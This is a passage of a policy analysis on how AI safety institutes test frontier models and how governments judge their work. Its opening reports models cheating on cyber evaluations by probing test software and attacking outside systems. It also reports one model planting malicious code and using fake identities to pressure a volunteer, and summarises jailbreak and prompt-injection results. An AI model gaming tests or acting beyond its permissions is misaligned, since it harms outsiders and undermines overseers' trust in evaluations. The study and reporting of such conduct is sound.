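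A model may pass a test without having the ability that the test is supposed to measure. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model it had examined for cheating attempted to cheat in cyber tests. The models were supposed to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated system. Instead, some looked up solutions online, attacked computers outside the task, or probed the testing software for the answer. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the study covered five models, and GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1 per cent of its runs.

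AISI used another AI model to monitor for cheating and checked this monitor against examples that people had found. This check cannot show how well the monitor detects kinds of cheating that nobody has noticed. Asking the tested models about their cheating was unreliable, because they described it as wrong less than half the time. The institute also reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results. To the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has raised its reported scores, but it accepts that these methods may work less well on more capable models.

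On 28 July, a week after that post, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that evaluators had given models a cyber task, open access to the internet and no filters against misuse. In 10 of 122 runs, models took a total of 19 unauthorised actions directed at real people and organisations. In the worst case, a model tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created false identities to pressure a volunteer to approve it. The volunteer refused, and investigators found no resulting harm.

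Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions that went beyond the task, and for nine of the ten runs in which they occurred. It went beyond the task in about a fifth of its 43 runs, compared with 8 per cent of runs overall. The public cannot use the model with these settings, so it might behave differently under ordinary conditions.

The institute accepted part of the blame. Its evaluators had not told the models to keep away from outsiders, and nobody was monitoring the runs in real time. In some runs, faulty instructions also made the task appear impossible to solve within the model's limits. In one of the most serious cases in the cheating study, evaluators had accidentally made the task impossible. An impossible task cannot measure whether a model has a skill, but it may show what the model does when it has no permitted way to succeed. AISI has since promised to check that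 tasks are solvable, restrict internet access and monitor tests as they run.

Outsiders also object that the field lacks settled methods. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, published on the OECD's AI site, argues that current evaluations fall short and that experts increasingly agree on the need to close the gap. Araujo and colleagues report complaints that institutes duplicate the work of standards bodies and may be too close to industry to be impartial.

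The institutes themselves acknowledge much of the first problem. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists the main points on which network members agreed in December 2025. They agreed that evaluators should state their purpose beforehand, describe their methods, report uncertainty, check for errors and make the main findings clear to non-specialists. They had not settled whether every evaluation needs a threat model, what to test first when money is short, how to test complete systems, or how much to publish.

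The AI safety institutes' first joint guidance, completed in July 2026, covers automatically scored tests of models. It leaves most of the harder work for later, including attempts to break safeguards, tests of models that act over many steps, and the interpretation of results. But the institutes' most consequential findings often come from this harder work, as they did with a model called Claude Mythos Preview.

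### The evaluation of Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The company considered the model's hacking ability so dangerous that it restricted access to selected organisations, which could use the model to help secure their software. Few officials and businesses could try it, so most had to judge a major claim about its abilities without testing it themselves.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the first, models had to break into a system to find a hidden string of characters. Mythos succeeded in 73 per cent of its attempts at expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. These tasks test skills separately, but a real attack requires many steps in the right order.

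For the second kind of test, the institute had built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A full attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking control of it, and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Mythos completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. On average it completed 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos failed on another simulation, Cooling Tower, which represents an industrial site. It got stuck on the site's ordinary office computers, so the result is weak evidence of whether it can attack industrial equipment.

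Three successes in ten attempts show that the attack is possible, but they give only a rough estimate of how often it would work. The true success rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. Mythos was still improving when it reached the limit on computing power, so an attacker who could pay for more might do better.

The simulated networks had no defenders, and Mythos faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, and that nobody could yet say whether it would succeed against good defences. This conclusion matches the evidence closely. It was also usable, because AISI advised organisations to install security updates, control access and keep logs, which is sensible whether or not Mythos can overcome good defences.

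Sceptics suspected that Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos' cyber capabilities, partly because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about as well on several tests and had not caused a catastrophe. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence. It distinguished finding a weakness in software from building an attack that exploits it, two skills that had been confused in the argument.

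Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one index for exploitation. On this index, Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some of the tests on which the two models had looked equal were so easy for both that they could not show a difference.

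The evidence on finding weaknesses was less clear. At 21 major organisations, the number of serious weaknesses recorded was 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic's programme also provided up to $100 million worth of free use, and older models might have found many of the same weaknesses with the same funding. In curl, which is widely used and heavily checked software, Mythos found one minor weakness, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than earlier tools. A fairer test would give an older model and Mythos the same code and budget.

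The dispute also had a simpler cause. People were discussing two versions of Mythos. Epoch AI found that an early version performed about as well as GPT-5.5, while the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. In May, AISI published results for a newer version, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Epoch AI attributes the Cooling Tower result to the version the partners had. If that is right, AISI's first post described a weaker model than the one already in use. Testing before release makes advice timely, but the developer may keep improving the model after giving testers their copy.

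Epoch AI's review is only partly an independent check, because Epoch AI used other organisations' scores and read several of AISI's results off published charts. Any error in AISI's scoring would have passed into the index, and AISI's simulated networks were among the tests that did most to put Mythos ahead of the trend. The review was better suited to finding problems of interpretation, such as the confusion over versions, than mistakes within a test.

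### The American evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI's first major evaluation of Chinese AI, published in September 2025, was much more openly political. President Trump's AI Action Plan had instructed the centre to evaluate advanced Chinese models. The evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some public and some private.

NIST reported that the best American model solved over 20 per cent more software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. One American model cost 35 per cent less on average for similar performance. The largest differences were in security. When testers used a common trick to get round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Software agents based on it were 12 times as likely as those based on the American models to obey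 malicious instructions planted to distract them from their task.

The announcement opened with a statement by Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, who called it an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) also drew attention to the word "adversary".

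In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford objects that the report implies espionage without any evidence that the models contain hidden surveillance or malicious code. Hartford also points out that DeepSeek published its models for anyone to download and run. A company can run a downloaded model on its own computers without sending its data to China. But the criticism does not undermine the security results, because a model that readily obeys malicious instructions is a risk to its users wherever they run it, even if its makers intended no harm.

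The finding on propaganda is more open to challenge. NIST announced that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives the underlying rates for one DeepSeek model on one set of questions. They were 5 per cent in English and 12 per cent in Chinese, against 2 to 3 per cent for the American models. The difference may be real, but a buyer would learn more from the rates than from the ratio. The test also covered only the Chinese government's claims, so it could not show whether American models repeat misleading claims that suit the American government.

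The government defends the tests on the grounds that the Action Plan told CAISI to look for foreign influence and security weaknesses in what it called adversaries' AI systems. A government has an interest in knowing about both. That justifies running the tests, but not Lutnick's broader conclusion about foreign AI, since CAISI had tested only one Chinese company's systems. His statement looks like symbolic use of the results. It may also have made the technical findings less credible abroad, where readers could reasonably wonder whether CAISI would have published a result that favoured DeepSeek.

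The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. It called the model the most capable Chinese one it had evaluated, but placed it about eight months behind the best American models. DeepSeek's own figures implied a gap of about two months. CAISI also found the model cheaper than the most comparable American one on five of seven benchmarks.

To estimate the gap, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations, where strong pupils reveal which questions are hard and hard questions reveal which pupils are strong. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The chance that a model solves a task is

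**p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))**

When a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, its chance of success is one half. CAISI then converted the abilities to a scale on which an extra 200 points roughly triples the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. On a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, GPT-5.5's 460-point lead gives it about a 93 per cent chance of success.

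The size of the gap varied greatly between tests:

| Benchmark | Who can see the tasks | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Public | 96% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | Public | 100% | 97% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Public | 81% | 74% |
| PortBench (software) | CAISI only | 78% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Restricted | 79% | 46% |

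DeepSeek's model may have been trained on some of the public questions, or very similar ones, in which case a high score would partly reflect memory. Alternatively, the restricted tests may measure different skills, in which the model is weaker. Either way, outsiders cannot inspect the tasks that did much to widen the gap.

CAISI sensibly chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, used the settings DeepSeek recommended, and reproduced one of the company's own scores to check that the model was running properly. Choosing tests beforehand prevents evaluators from picking tests whose results they like, but they still have to decide what to include and how much weight to give each subject. CAISI weighted five subjects equally, and a user who cared mainly about mathematics would see a much smaller gap. DeepSeek's score on the centre's cyber benchmark was also partly an estimate, because CAISI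 had results for only some of the tasks.

Results from Britain's AISI provide a partial check on the American estimate. AISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro and another recent open model performed like leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. It tested only cyber skills, so its estimate does not contradict the American one, but a minister who heard "eight months" from one institute and "four" from the other could easily think they disagreed. In July 2026 the two institutes jointly evaluated a Chinese model, Kimi K3, and again found it behind the leading American models. CAISI warned that its score was less certain because it came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

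### Who can check the work

CAISI's results are easiest for outsiders to check when the Chinese model tested is one that anyone can download. A university with enough computing power can run DeepSeek V4 Pro on the public benchmarks and compare its scores with CAISI's. It should expect some differences, since CAISI notes that its own scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of different instructions, tools and limits on computing power. To tell whether a difference is an error, the university therefore also needs CAISI's settings.

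For a restricted model such as Mythos Preview, most outsiders have access to neither the model nor the full set of tasks. Institutes have good reasons for some of this secrecy. Published questions can end up in the training data of later models and ruin the test, and a detailed account of how to defeat a safeguard would help criminals. In a post that AISI summarises, Canada's institute proposes publishing the purpose and method of every evaluation while withholding sensitive material, such as questions about weapons or techniques for defeating safeguards.

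The Trends Report also does not name the models or companies behind its results. AISI explains that it wanted to show general trends rather than rank products. But a reader who learns that one model's safeguards withstood an expert for ten minutes and another's for over seven hours cannot tell which company should improve, or compare those results with what the companies say about their own safeguards.

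The developer can check a result on its own model and has a strong motive to find errors that make the model look dangerous, but it has less reason to look for errors that make the model look safe. Another institute has no such commercial interest and may be allowed to see secret material, but the network's members share methods and so could miss the same errors. After the July incident, AISI said it intended to work on an outside review with METR, an independent organisation that also tests advanced models. METR has the necessary expertise, but AISI would help decide what METR examined.

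Everyone else has to judge by the signs that Cash and colleagues describe, such as an organisation's record and its apparent independence. AISI's willingness to publish its own failures and CAISI's report that a Chinese model was cheaper are two such signs. They are better evidence of honesty than of accuracy, because a candid evaluator can still set an impossible task without noticing. Such errors are hardest for outsiders to find in tests of dangerous abilities in unreleased models, which are also the tests that are hardest for governments to get from anyone else.

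## How governments and overseers judge AI safety institutes

Ministers, MPs and campaigners judge AI safety institutes, though few of them can check the institutes' tests. Their judgments influence what the institutes can spend, study and demand. Most published judgments are about Britain's AISI.

### What the British government counts

The official record of AISI's performance is mainly a list of things it has done. In its annual report for the year to March 2026, DSIT (2026), then the department responsible for AISI, said the institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, secured access agreements with the major developers and grown to over 100 technical staff. The department also mentioned the Trends Report and called Inspect, AISI's free software for running tests, an international reference point.

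AISI also reviews its own year. Beaumont (2025), in *Our 2025 year in review*, lists ten achievements from the year in which Adam Beaumont joined as director. Most of the items in the two accounts bear on technical quality or usability, but each leaves something open:

| What officials report | Closest criterion | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| More than 30 models tested | Technical quality | How good the tests were, since a careless test counts as much as a careful one |
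| 62,000 vulnerabilities found in a test of AI agents | Technical quality | How serious they were and how many anyone repaired |
| A study of AI persuasion with over 76,000 participants, published in the journal Science | Technical quality | Whether any official used it |
| Inspect in use by governments, companies and academics | Usability | Whether it made their tests better |
| Exercises and briefings for security officials | Usability | What the officials did differently afterwards |
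| Access agreements with developers | Usability, because advice is most useful before a release | Whether the agreements would survive a political dispute |

The persuasion study has the clearest outside check, because it was published in *Science*, a peer-reviewed journal. Neither account measures legitimacy, such as whether people outside government consider AISI impartial.

DSIT also has key indicators, but none of them would show a change in AISI's work. DSIT places AISI under an outcome called "technology you can trust", whose only key indicator is the share of adults who say they experienced potentially harmful online content or behaviour in a four-week period. AISI could miss a dangerous ability in every model it tested and this number would probably stay the same. DSIT does track how often researchers cite British research in general, compared with other work in the same field, but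 citations would be a poor measure of AISI because it cannot publish some of its most important results.

Some of this vagueness is hard to avoid. If testers help a developer repair a safeguard and no attack follows, nobody can tell whether one would have happened otherwise. Counting changed policies would not be fair either. DSIT said in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, its announcement of the Trends Report, that the report was not meant to make policy recommendations.

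AISI can also influence policy in ways that published figures would not measure. In August 2025 its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, became the prime minister's AI adviser and began to split her time between Downing Street and the institute, according to the government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025). She could explain a test result on the day the prime minister needed it. Gluckman and colleagues think this kind of brokerage often matters more than reports.

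### Strong expertise and missing powers

Outside judges mostly agree with the government about AISI's expertise, but think Britain has no good way to act on it. The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group on data and AI, published its assessment on 13 July 2026. According to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), it found that AISI had world-class technical capacity but relied on companies' cooperation and was disconnected from regulatory action. The group wants a dedicated regulator that could compel developers to provide models for testing, set conditions for their release and intervene when somebody identifies a harm.

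AISI passes on technical quality but fails on usability, for reasons that have little to do with how it writes its reports. One of Carol Weiss's conditions for instrumental use was that identifiable people have the authority to make the decision. If AISI finds that a new model helps novices make a virus, the developer can repair the model, delay it or release it anyway. A minister can call the company but has no specific power to stop the release.

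The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026) takes the same view in more detail. The MPs called AISI an internationally recognised centre of expertise and its work "invaluable". They also identified ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety, which fall into two groups of five.

Filling the first five gaps would give advisers and regulators better evidence:

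- a legal power to obtain models for testing
- independent verification of companies' safety claims
- safety evidence before a model's release
- compulsory reporting of incidents
- protection for whistleblowers

The other five concern what somebody does with the evidence:

- definitions of unacceptable harm and risk
- controls on training and on companies' internal use of models
- a power to stop a release
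- safeguards for models that nobody can recall once they are public
- liability for harm

None of the ten is a complaint about how well AISI runs its tests. The committee also wants to keep the institute out of enforcement. As the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* explains, ministers would decide which risks society should accept, AISI would supply technical evidence and a separate regulator would enforce the rules. This resembles the EU's division of labour in food safety. At present, companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them. The choice of threshold depends partly on how bad a mistake would be, so the MPs are objecting partly to the legitimacy of letting a company that profits from a release decide how much risk other people should bear.

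The praise is weaker evidence of technical quality than it may appear, because MPs, like other outsiders, have to judge AISI by its reputation and staff. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) calls AISI "highly effective" because it has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, organisations around the world have adopted its tools, and it has recruited talented people on lower salaries than companies offer. The paper's source for the vulnerabilities is DSIT's annual report, so this outside verdict partly repeats the official one.

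Parliament has also criticised AISI's own conduct. On 7 September 2026 Liam Byrne, chair of the business committee, wrote to AISI's new director, Henry de Zoete, to complain that AISI had taken almost two months to reply to the committee's July request for a meeting (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). AISI had then proposed a date when Parliament was not sitting. Byrne wrote that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament".

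This complaint concerned legitimacy, because a public body that advises on serious risks should answer to elected representatives. It also produced a visible result sooner than the other criticisms. AISI gave evidence on 13 October, after former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic and representatives of four AI companies had done so, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The larger recommendations need a new law, which ministers have so far resisted.

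### The White House request

MPs had worried about access to models since AISI's first year. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that in May 2024 a committee found AISI had been unable to get some developers' models for testing before release. In 2026 the American government also became an obstacle to access.

In June the US Department of Commerce barred Anthropic from offering its two most advanced models to foreigners without a licence. According to the University of Surrey, the company could not separate foreign from domestic users at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone until the government lifted the controls on 1 July. A minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been able to test both models, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. In July another committee of MPs responded to the restrictions by warning that Britain risked losing access to AI "at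 the whim of its partners", as quoted in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Government must set out strategy to achieve sovereign AI capabilities*.

On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it first, although similar American bodies had been able to. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release testing. De Zoete told MPs that Anthropic had said nobody outside the United States had access to the model. At about the same time, OpenAI did let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its release, and the government cited this test when it defended the institute, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*.

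Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until American authorities had reviewed them. According to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*, the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before sharing the models with partners. A senior American official told Politico that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the request the next day to Bloomberg, whose story appears in Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

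Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI regained access after 17 days. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models. According to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, he credited talks with the American government and developers, including discussions at the United Nations and a meeting King Charles hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland. When a reporter asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

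It remains unclear how much access AISI lost. Ministers never confirmed a general loss of access, according to a Reuters story in The Indian Express. The reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, but the only model Narayan named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, so his announcement did not show which OpenAI or Anthropic models AISI could test again.

Even a short delay can make a test less useful. OpenAI and Anthropic released three new models on 22 September, two days before Politico's story. If AISI first sees a model after its release, it can still warn hospitals and banks, but the developer can no longer fix a safeguard before criminals start probing it.

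### The case for voluntary access

Ministers have given two main reasons for not putting AISI's access into law. The first is that other regulators are better placed to act. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use (*AI Security Institute*, 2025, Parallel Parliament's copy of the parliamentary record). The financial regulator, for example, would then be responsible for a bank's chatbot.

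This works for harms that arise in a particular industry. It doesn't help if an AI agent breaks out of a developer's test system and attacks a stranger's computer, because no bank or hospital has put the agent to use. The business committee therefore wants safeguards to apply while companies are still developing their models. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses of Parliament, makes the related point that regulators cannot test models before release or block those that pose unacceptable risks.

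The second reason is that legal pressure could end Britain's pre-release access to the most advanced models. In August 2026 Narayan called Britain's position "really, really unique", as only the United States also had such access. He was willing to consider compulsory testing if it became the best way to protect the public, according to ITPro's *Reports*.

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, was more sceptical. Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* reports that on 6 December he responded to Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, the intelligence service, who had just suggested that developers must allow independent testing. Reynolds said that a law forcing developers to allow it might lead to Britain losing the models altogether. He argued that having rules and "no one to regulate" would be just as bad as having all the companies and no rules.

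Reynolds has a point about the limits of national law. If Britain required testing before a model could be sold to British customers, a developer could choose not to sell there. Criminals abroad could still use the model against a British hospital, and AISI would know less about what the model could do.

But the September episode weakens his argument, because Britain had no such law and the White House still asked American companies to withhold their models. The threat to access also came from a foreign government, which neither a British law nor a friendly relationship with developers can control. A law would help more against a company that preferred not to submit its model.

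A power to compel testing could also reduce the quality of the tests. At present, a developer might tell AISI about a weakness in confidence so that they can fix it together. If AISI's findings could lead a regulator to block the model, the developer would have a reason to hand over only what the law required. A separate regulator would not remove this problem, because it would still use AISI's evidence. That evidence might then be more usable but less complete. Neither the committee nor the ministers have shown how large this effect would be.

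### The European scientific panel

The EU's AI Act of 2024 gives scientists a legal route to the regulator. Under the Act, the European Commission appoints a scientific panel whose members must have relevant expertise and be independent of AI developers. The expertise requirement concerns technical quality, and the independence requirement mainly concerns legitimacy.

If the panel has reason to suspect that a general-purpose AI model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, it can send a "qualified alert" to the Commission's AI Office, with the facts and its reasons. The Office may then take the following steps:

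1. It can demand documents and information from the developer.
2. If these are not enough, or if it needs to investigate a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.
3. It can require the developer to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Commission can also fine a developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers took effect in August 2026.

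Suppose the panel and AISI both conclude that a model helps novices to make a virus. AISI can tell the developer and British ministers, but the developer decides what to do. The panel can alert the AI Office, which has the power to take the model off the European market. This meets Weiss's condition about authority, but it does not guarantee a decision, because the Act allows the AI Office to respond to an alert but does not oblige it to use its powers.

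The panel is also a group of experts, whereas AISI has its own laboratory staff. The panel can ask the Commission to request information from a developer, but it may need tests run by others to make an alert persuasive. The European arrangement is therefore stronger on usability, while AISI is probably better at producing new evidence. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the business committee would like Britain to have both strengths.

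### Names, remits and money

Politicians have also judged the institutes by deciding what they should work on. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said its scientists would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and the loss of human control, and were not looking into freedom of speech or "deciding what counts as bias or discrimination" (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*).

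The government presented this as a change of name only. According to a written statement in Parallel Parliament (2025), the new name better reflects the priorities the team had "always focused on", and other parts of the department deal with bias. But Beaumont wrote at the end of the year that AISI had "shifted to a clearer, more focused remit". If Beaumont is right, a ministerial decision changed which research AISI does.

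The AI Now Institute, an American research group, criticised the move to security. In a January 2026 debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026), a member of the House of Lords also objected, saying that the new name confused two distinct concepts, and called for binding laws instead of advisory powers.

AISI's remit matters most to people whose problems fall outside it. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published in September 2026, describes AI systems that profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people. AISI could run flawless tests for biological weapons without addressing this problem. Parkhurst would call it issue bias if the government treated those tests as its main evidence on whether AI is safe. Kyle could reply that a small body has to specialise, and that its scientists would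 lose credibility if they had to rule on political speech.

A similar change in the United States altered the institute's purpose more sharply. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre kept its voluntary agreements with developers and its tests for cyber and biological risks. Its new mission also included protecting American technology from what the government considered burdensome foreign regulation.

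*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, treats the two renamings as part of a single move from safety to security. It argues that this move may let AI escape the debate, disclosure and oversight that people normally expect in politics. Under the criteria for advice, a security remit may make an institute more useful to ministers but harder for the public to hold to account.

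The American centre has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (Associated Press, on WSOC-TV, 30 November 2026). It receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, which implies about $80 million for AISI. Britain's 2026 Budget included a further £120 million for AISI, according to Professional Security Magazine's *Budget comments* (2026).

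The US Department of Commerce created the American institute without a specific law, which made it easier for a later commerce secretary to change its name and purpose. A bill in the House of Representatives, H.R. 9363, would give the renamed centre a legal basis. That would make it harder for one official to redirect or close it, though Congress would still have to fund it each year. AISI has no statutory powers either, so its remit depends heavily on ministers.

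### Technical standing and political decisions

Beaumont attributes AISI's influence to its good technical work, writing that developers keep working with the institute because its evaluations are "rigorous, reproducible and grounded in real‑world risk". An alternative explanation is that politicians decide what the institute can study, which models it can access and whether it survives, and that its technical work matters only within those limits.

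Both explanations could be partly true, so the most informative observations are those that only one of them can easily account for.

| Observation | Better explained by |
|---|---|
| American bodies could test Mythos 5.1 before its release, but nobody outside the United States could | Political decisions |
| AISI regained access after diplomatic talks, with no reported change in its tests | Political decisions |
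| A commerce secretary gave the American institute a new name and purpose | Political decisions |
| Evaluators in other countries chose to use Inspect, although Britain could not order them to | Technical standing |
| Developers worked with AISI to repair weaknesses it had found in their safeguards | Technical standing |

The exclusion of foreign evaluators from Mythos 5.1 is the clearest case, because it was based on nationality rather than technical standing. The rule treated the best evaluators and the weaker ones alike. AISI's security incident in July could have given American officials a technical reason for caution, but the official quoted by Politico did not mention it.

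Repairs to safeguards are the best evidence that the institutes' work is technically sound. A minister can persuade a company to let testers in, but the company's engineers can only repair weaknesses that exist. Political ties also do not explain why an independent American evaluator would build its tests with Inspect, which is British software. Inspect is free, which must help, but that is not enough to explain the choice, since plenty of free software goes unused.

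Developers may have given AISI unusual access to models before release because they value its expertise, or because they wanted good relations with the government that hosted the first international summit on AI safety. A minister mentions in ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) that other countries showed interest in AISI after it evaluated Claude Mythos. Those governments might have been attracted by AISI's skill, or simply by what it had seen of a model that few others could obtain.

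The most visible recent case of influence is just as hard to interpret. On 29 November 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) sent a four-page letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. He had it published the next day, when he told a committee of MPs that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, AISI wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems.

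Burnham quoted AISI's main conclusion along with its caveat. The institute believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, but remained "highly uncertain". This plainly stated uncertainty did not stop a politician from using the advice, so technical quality and usability did not conflict in this case.

Burnham also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, AISI would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting. This gives the institute a practical role in preparing policy. Burnham also used the letter publicly to support his case for an international agreement, so it served a symbolic purpose too.

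A cyberattack had forced Britain's work and pensions department to take services offline the week before, and Burnham said the attackers had used AI. In The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, the journalist Tom Ough credits both the attack and the letter with getting the prime minister "truly exercised" about AI. Burnham had also spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November, the day before the letter's date. It is therefore impossible to know how he would have responded to AISI's letter alone.

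## International scientific panels on AI

AI safety institutes test models and mainly advise their own governments. Two international bodies review published research on AI for governments everywhere, roughly as the IPCC does for climate change. They do no testing, and neither can order a company or a country to do anything.

The older body writes the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments requested at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award. The first edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

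The UN General Assembly created the newer body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Bengio co-chairs it with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The panel released a preliminary report in July 2026 (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

### Authors, reviewers and governments

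| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the authors | Bengio leads more than 30 writers, but the report's account of its process does not explain who chose them | The Secretary-General recommends 40 people, and the General Assembly appoints them for three years |
| Who reviews drafts | Outside specialists, then government nominees, senior researchers, companies and civil society groups | The members themselves, since the founding resolution requires no outside review |
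| What governments may change | Nothing directly; their nominees comment and the writers decide | Nothing; governments can give their views at meetings up to twice a year |
| How often it reports | Two editions so far, about a year apart | Once a year, with shorter briefs when the panel sees a need |
| What it may not say | Which specific policies to adopt | Which policies to adopt, or anything about military AI |

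The panel's founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), allows no more than two members with the same nationality or affiliation and bars UN employees from serving. The United Nations' *FAQ* reports that more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, and states that the panel's findings are "not subject to UN review or approval".

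The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed that an advisory council review the panel's draft report, to balance scientific independence with political legitimacy. The *AI policy labs submission to the UN 2025* (2025) proposed that a scientific advisory board peer review the panel's work. The resolution includes neither body, although it lets the panel consult outside experts informally.

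The *International AI Safety Report* has more outside reviewers, but they include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose models it assesses. The writers can reject any comment, but a reader would have to see the comments and replies to know how often they accepted the companies' comments. The report also has close ties to the British government, which commissioned it, and AISI houses part of its secretariat, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

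Unlike the IPCC, neither body lets governments approve a summary line by line. Governments therefore cannot remove an awkward figure, but they can disown a report more easily because they never agreed to its wording.

The two bodies also share people. Besides Bengio, the computer scientists Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf are senior advisers to the *International AI Safety Report* and members of the UN panel. If both bodies' reports give the same warning, a minister should not count it as two independent confirmations, especially since the reports draw on much of the same research.

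### Policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive

The UN panel describes its work as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", and the *International AI Safety Report* follows a similar rule. Experts may explain how well different measures work and what each would involve, but they may not tell governments which to choose. This makes their role much like that of Pielke's honest brokers.

A statement can use words such as "must" or "need" without breaking the rule. "Countries need reliable electricity to run data centres" is a factual claim, and a country that does not want data centres can ignore it. A fair test is therefore whether the text names the aim and gives evidence that the measure would serve it.

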